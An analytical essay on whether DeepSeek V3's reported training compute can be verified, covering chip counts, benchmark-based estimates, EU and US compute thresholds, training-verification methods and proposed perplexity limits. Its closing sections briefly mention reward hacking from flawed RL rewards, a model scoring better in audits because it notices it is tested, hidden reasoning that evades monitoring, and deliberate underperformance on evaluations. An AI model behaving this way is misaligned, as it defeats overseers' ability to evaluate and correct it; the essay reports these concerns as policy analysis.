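If DeepSeek had 10,000 chips, V3's final training run would have used about 3 percent of their computing capacity for a year. With 50,000 chips, it would have used about 0.6 percent, or 1.3 percent after adjusting for the slower H20s in SemiAnalysis's mix. DeepSeek could have owned every chip SemiAnalysis counted and still have trained V3 as it reported. SemiAnalysis did not argue otherwise, and accepted that the $6 million covered the GPU cost of pretraining.

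It is also not unusual for a company with 10,000 H800s to train its main model on 2,048 of them. Patel and colleagues wrote that all AI developers have many more chips than they commit to a single run, partly because it is hard to bring them together in one place. Developers also need chips for research, which can take several times as many GPU-hours as a final run, and High-Flyer needed them for trading.

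Running the models for users also takes chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek does this on H800s, using groups of 32 chips to process users' questions and groups of 144 to generate the answers. Each chip in the larger groups produces about 1,850 tokens a second. At that rate, generating answers for 100,000 people at once, at 20 tokens a second each, would take about 1,100 chips, more than half the number used to train V3.

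The number of chips matters for whether DeepSeek could have hidden a larger training run. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, those chips alone could have completed a run ten times the reported size in about four months. But DeepSeek would have had to connect them in one cluster and take them away from other work, and its engineers described a network of just over 2,000 chips.

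The type of chip matters even less to the compute claim. H100s do arithmetic no faster than H800s, so if DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s, it would have been hiding a breach of export controls, but its figure for the size of the run could still have been correct.

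## How far benchmark scores can check a compute claim

Anyone estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores has to assume how efficiently the developer turned compute into ability. If that assumption is off by some factor, the compute estimate is off by the same factor. This limits what anyone could have proved about V3 from its scores, and it would limit regulators who tried to use scores to enforce a compute threshold.

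### From a score to an estimate of compute

Suppose that scores rise by about the same number of points whenever useful compute grows tenfold:

S = a + b × log₁₀(C × E)

Here S is the score and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the developer's compute efficiency relative to a reference developer, whose E is 1, so a developer with E = 3 gets as much from one operation as the reference developer gets from three. The slope b is the number of points gained when C × E grows tenfold, and a is a constant that sets the height of the line. Solving for compute gives:

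estimated C = 10^((S − a) ÷ b) ÷ E

An observer can look up the benchmark score S and fit a and b to models whose compute is public, but has to assume a value for E. If E is actually 3 and the observer assumes 1, the compute estimate will be three times too high. Running more tests on the model doesn't fix this, because they only measure S more precisely.

The slope is uncertain too. On Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), Meta's 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 imply about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. The real slope may be steeper, since Meta used the larger model to improve the smaller one. The table applies the formula to V3's score of 133.0 with slopes of 5.3 and 10. Each estimate assumes that DeepSeek was exactly as efficient as the developer of another model.

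| Model assumed to match V3's efficiency | Estimate for V3 at 5.3 points per tenfold | Estimate for V3 at 10 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

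DeepSeek's reported token and parameter counts imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the lower slope, the estimates range from 1/27 of that figure to 65 times it. Only the two comparisons using Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were available when V3 came out, and both would have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding most of its training.

Epoch AI takes the compute figures for many models as given and combines them with its index to estimate how much of the gain in capability came from more compute and how much from better software. But an observer checking a compute figure can't also use it to measure efficiency. If DeepSeek had understated V3's compute tenfold, the calculation would overstate DeepSeek's efficiency by the same factor.

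### How false a claim has to be before it stands out

Suppose developers' efficiency at any one date follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. About two-thirds of developers then fall between a third of the average efficiency and three times the average. An observer who treats only the most efficient 2 percent as suspicious has to set the limit at two standard deviations, or nine times the average.

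A developer of average efficiency would cross that limit only if it understated its compute by more than ninefold. Efficiency varies among developers, so the test would miss some inefficient developers that understated their compute and wrongly flag a few honest ones. It would flag about 9 percent of developers that understated their compute by half and 54 percent of those that understated it tenfold. The understatement would have to be about 55-fold for the test to catch 95 percent.

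The factor of three is an assumption, but it can be roughly measured from Epoch AI's figures. Seven other non-reasoning models with known or estimated compute came out within four months of V3: Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B, the two Llama 4 models and GPT-4.5. The standard deviation of E across these models, calculated from their scores and compute, is 4.6-fold with the lower slope and 4.9-fold with the higher one. Leaving out GPT-4.5, by far the largest model, reduces the second figure to 3.3-fold and doesn't change the first.

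So the real spread is probably wider than three-fold. Seven models are a small sample, and some of the variation comes from errors in the scores and compute estimates, but an observer checking a claim faces the same errors. With a five-fold spread, the limit would be 25-fold, and the test would flag only about 28 percent of tenfold understatements.

At its stated compute, V3 was about three to four times as efficient as the average of those seven models. If it had really used ten times as much compute, it would have been about a third as efficient as the average. Both results are within one standard deviation of the average, so neither would have looked unusual.

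### A legal threshold in the middle of the range

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. DeepSeek's figure puts V3 at about a third of that threshold.

For V3 to have crossed it, DeepSeek would have needed to train on roughly 40 to 45 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, depending on how one counts attention. At the speed DeepSeek's engineers measured, that run would have taken 2,048 chips about 147 to 165 days. DeepSeek released V3 about 230 days after V2, so the run would have fitted between the two releases. Renting the chips would have cost up to $16 million.

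The scores can't rule it out either. With a three-fold spread, an estimate based on scores is reliable to within a factor of nine in each direction. A regulator could be confident that a model was under the threshold only if the estimate was below about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and confident that it was over only if the estimate was above 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The stated or estimated compute of V3, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B falls between those limits.

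The Commission asks for much more precision than that. Its guidelines of July 2025 accept developers' estimates if accurate to within 30 percent. Developers can multiply the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation, or calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data, the same two methods outsiders used on V3. On Epoch AI's index, a 30 percent difference in compute corresponds to 0.6 points at the lower slope and 1.1 at the higher one, less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score.

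The total under the Act includes work meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The work beyond pretraining adds little to V3's total, since generating its fine-tuning examples probably took less than half a percent of the GPU-hours. It could add much more for a model trained with a lot of RL.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can use benchmark results, among other criteria, to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. So a regulator worried about what V3 could do would not need to work out how DeepSeek had trained it.

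American compute thresholds have the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less compute than that, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic had been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP.

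The disclosure surprised people who follow the subject closely. Vladimir Nesov had initially guessed from prices and hardware, rather than scores, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov wrote that several of them had probably used less than 10²⁶, which would make the original guess at least three times too high for those models. Nesov also noted that the word "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more.

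### Which false claims would show up in scores

A developer that understates its compute will seem to have an unusually good model for the compute it reports. It might do this to stay under a legal threshold, conceal banned chips or look efficient to investors. Benchmark scores could expose an extreme understatement, such as a claim to have trained a frontier model with a thousandth of the usual compute. They are little use for detecting the two- or three-fold understatement that would get a developer under a threshold.

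Overstating compute makes a model look inefficient, which arouses little suspicion because inefficient models are common. Grok-2 scored below V3 despite using far more compute, and an observer would reasonably attribute that to differences in efficiency. A developer might exaggerate to impress investors or recruits. It would have a more serious motive if inspectors ever required companies to account for all their chips. A company that had used 5 million GPU-hours could claim to have spent them all on a model like V3, which took about 2.8 million, and hide a second model trained with the other 2.2 million.

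Scores are harder to interpret when a developer doesn't disclose its RL, because RL raises them with so little compute that the gain looks like hidden pretraining. Comparing results across tests helps tell the two apart. If a model is far better than its rivals at competition maths but no better at recalling obscure facts, RL is a more likely explanation than a larger pretraining run. When a developer releases the base model, as DeepSeek did with V3, outsiders can also test it before any RL. Companies mostly keep quiet about RL to protect their methods, though a rule that counted only pretraining would also give them a legal reason to do so.

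A developer that secretly distilled another company's model can also appear to have hidden some of its compute. It usually hides the distillation because it Broke the other company's terms of service or wants credit for abilities it took from the other model. The other company can search its customer records for suspicious use, and those records are much better evidence than a benchmark.

Benchmark scores alone can't show that a developer reported a false GPU-hour count unless critics can rule out the developer's efficiency, RL and distillation as explanations for the scores, which nobody could do for V3.

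### Checks that don't rely on scores

Researchers have proposed more direct ways to verify a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent layers of verification for use between rival states. Two rely on devices attached to AI chips, one on features inside the chips, and the other three on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The table compares the main options for a case like V3.

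| Check | What it needs | What it would have settled about V3 | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of the training | Saved checkpoints, code, the data in order and a trusted cluster | Training tokens, and so the training compute | Possible with a cooperative developer, but a dishonest one may be able to fool it |
| Proof of training data | Checkpoints and the declared data | Whether DeepSeek trained on the text it declared | Researchers have tested it on small models |
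| Chip records | Secure logs, network taps or power meters in place before training | GPU-hours, and whether the chips did the declared work | Unfinished hardware and software |
| Inspections and interviews | Access to data centres and staff | Number and type of chips, and possibly a hidden run | Available now, with uncertain reliability |

One way to check a compute claim is to re-run parts of the training. The developer gives a verifier a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, from the initial random numbers to the released model. The developer also provides the training code and the exact data used between each checkpoint and the next. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

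Suppose DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens and declared 14.8 trillion. If it had spread the extra training evenly, every interval between checkpoints would show about twice as much learning as the declared data could produce, and repeating any one interval would expose the discrepancy. If it had put all the extra training into one interval, a random sample might miss that interval, so the verifier should also check the intervals in which the parameters changed most. The verifier would also have to confirm that the first checkpoint's parameters were random, because DeepSeek could have started from a model it had already trained.

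Repeating 1 percent of V3's pretraining would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $53,000 at DeepSeek's rental price. Access is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the verifier would need DeepSeek's training text, which the company has never released, and a cluster that both sides trust. Nebius needed 256 newer chips to train the V3 design, so a handful of chips would not be enough.

Repeating training exactly is also difficult, because chips round slightly differently when they do the same sums in a different order. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit to some extent. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved research problem. But if DeepSeek had kept its checkpoints and wanted to prove its token count, partial re-runs would have been the most direct way to do it.

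**Proof of training data.** In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a test that takes less compute. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should predict the data from the interval just before it unusually well. A verifier can check this without repeating any training. If DeepSeek had declared the wrong text, or the right text in the wrong order, the verifier would not find this improvement.

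The test is better at confirming declared data than at finding undeclared data. A developer could add a small amount of undeclared text without much effect on the results. Doubling the data would be harder to hide, but a verifier would probably still want to repeat some of the training to rule it out with confidence.

The GPU-hours could come from logs that the developer cannot alter. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise account of their activity, but a state would have to trust the manufacturer, and older chips might need replacing. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips for comparison with the declared work, and some taps would work with existing machines.

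Measuring power is simpler. An H800 module draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in V3's reported run would have used at most about 2 million kilowatt-hours. A run ten times as large at similar power would have used around 20 million. That difference would be obvious on a meter covering only that cluster, but much less obvious on the bill for a data centre that High-Flyer also used for trading. Power readings also can't show whether the chips were training V3 or something else, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running.

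These devices have to be installed before training starts, and nobody had installed them on DeepSeek's cluster in 2024. DeepSeek may still have ordinary company logs, but those would be easier to edit.

Inspectors could have counted DeepSeek's chips in 2025 and checked whether they included H100s, but they could not have learned from the chips alone how DeepSeek had used them the year before. Interviewers could have asked staff, who might have known, since it would have been hard to hide a run several times the declared size from all 139 of the V3 paper's technical authors.

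Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most ready of their six layers. They can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer would also take a considerable risk by reporting to a foreign government. Intelligence agencies need no cooperation, but outsiders can't easily check their conclusions, as the anonymous American claims about DeepSeek's H100s showed.

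Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. V3's reported run is at the bottom of that range, and R1's reinforcement learning, which used 512 chips for under 12 days, is well below it. A system built on their proposals might have verified V3's training run but missed the training that turned V3 into R1.

### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

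In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit based on a different measure, how well a model predicts text. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures on this measure for the company's models and argued that developers should use it for shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

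Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a developer can set a limit on either.

Measuring perplexity avoids having to guess a developer's efficiency, because better methods and more compute both lower the loss. It would also have been easy to do for V3, since anyone with enough hardware can run the released base model on new text, though they can't count its training tokens that way. Closed models are harder to assess. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz noted that companies are difficult to compare because results depend on a model's training data and how it divides text into tokens.

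Mowshowitz's other objection was that perplexity "only measures pretraining". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same point for Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, and published the company's own loss figures. Kaplan compared OpenAI's with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
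|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable but puts no upper bound on its abilities. A perplexity limit would treat V3 and R1 as identical because they share a base model. It could also have stopped Llama 3.1 405B before V3, since Llama was slightly better at predicting text, although V3 did better on most of the other tests.

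Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. As 机器之心 reported, a developer could change how it ends pretraining, or add other training objectives, and make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. In an extreme example from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov pointed out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

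The objection most relevant to R1 is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more RL. They could take a smaller base model within the limit and do much more RL on it, or move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a mistake in the RL reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

The evidence for that danger is limited so far. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models with similar later training, the largest had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, at 2.67, and the smallest had the highest, at 3.19. But Kaplan acknowledged that the largest was also the most likely to notice it was being tested, which could have improved its result. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them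 harder to monitor.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent as fast as the best open models improved overall. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow by less under a real limit, since developers would have more reason to invest in RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time to find better training methods.

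However, Shen and colleagues found that RL works better on models with more pretraining, so it cannot fully replace pretraining. A strict enough limit on pretraining would probably slow the later stages as well.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add limits based on the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. A developer could still lie about its scores or have a model underperform, but making the product worse would drive customers away, and evaluators with access could repeat the tests.

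A shift toward RL would make compute harder to verify. Outsiders could calculate V3's pretraining operations closely from its design and token count, but Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero's RL was about 100 times too high.
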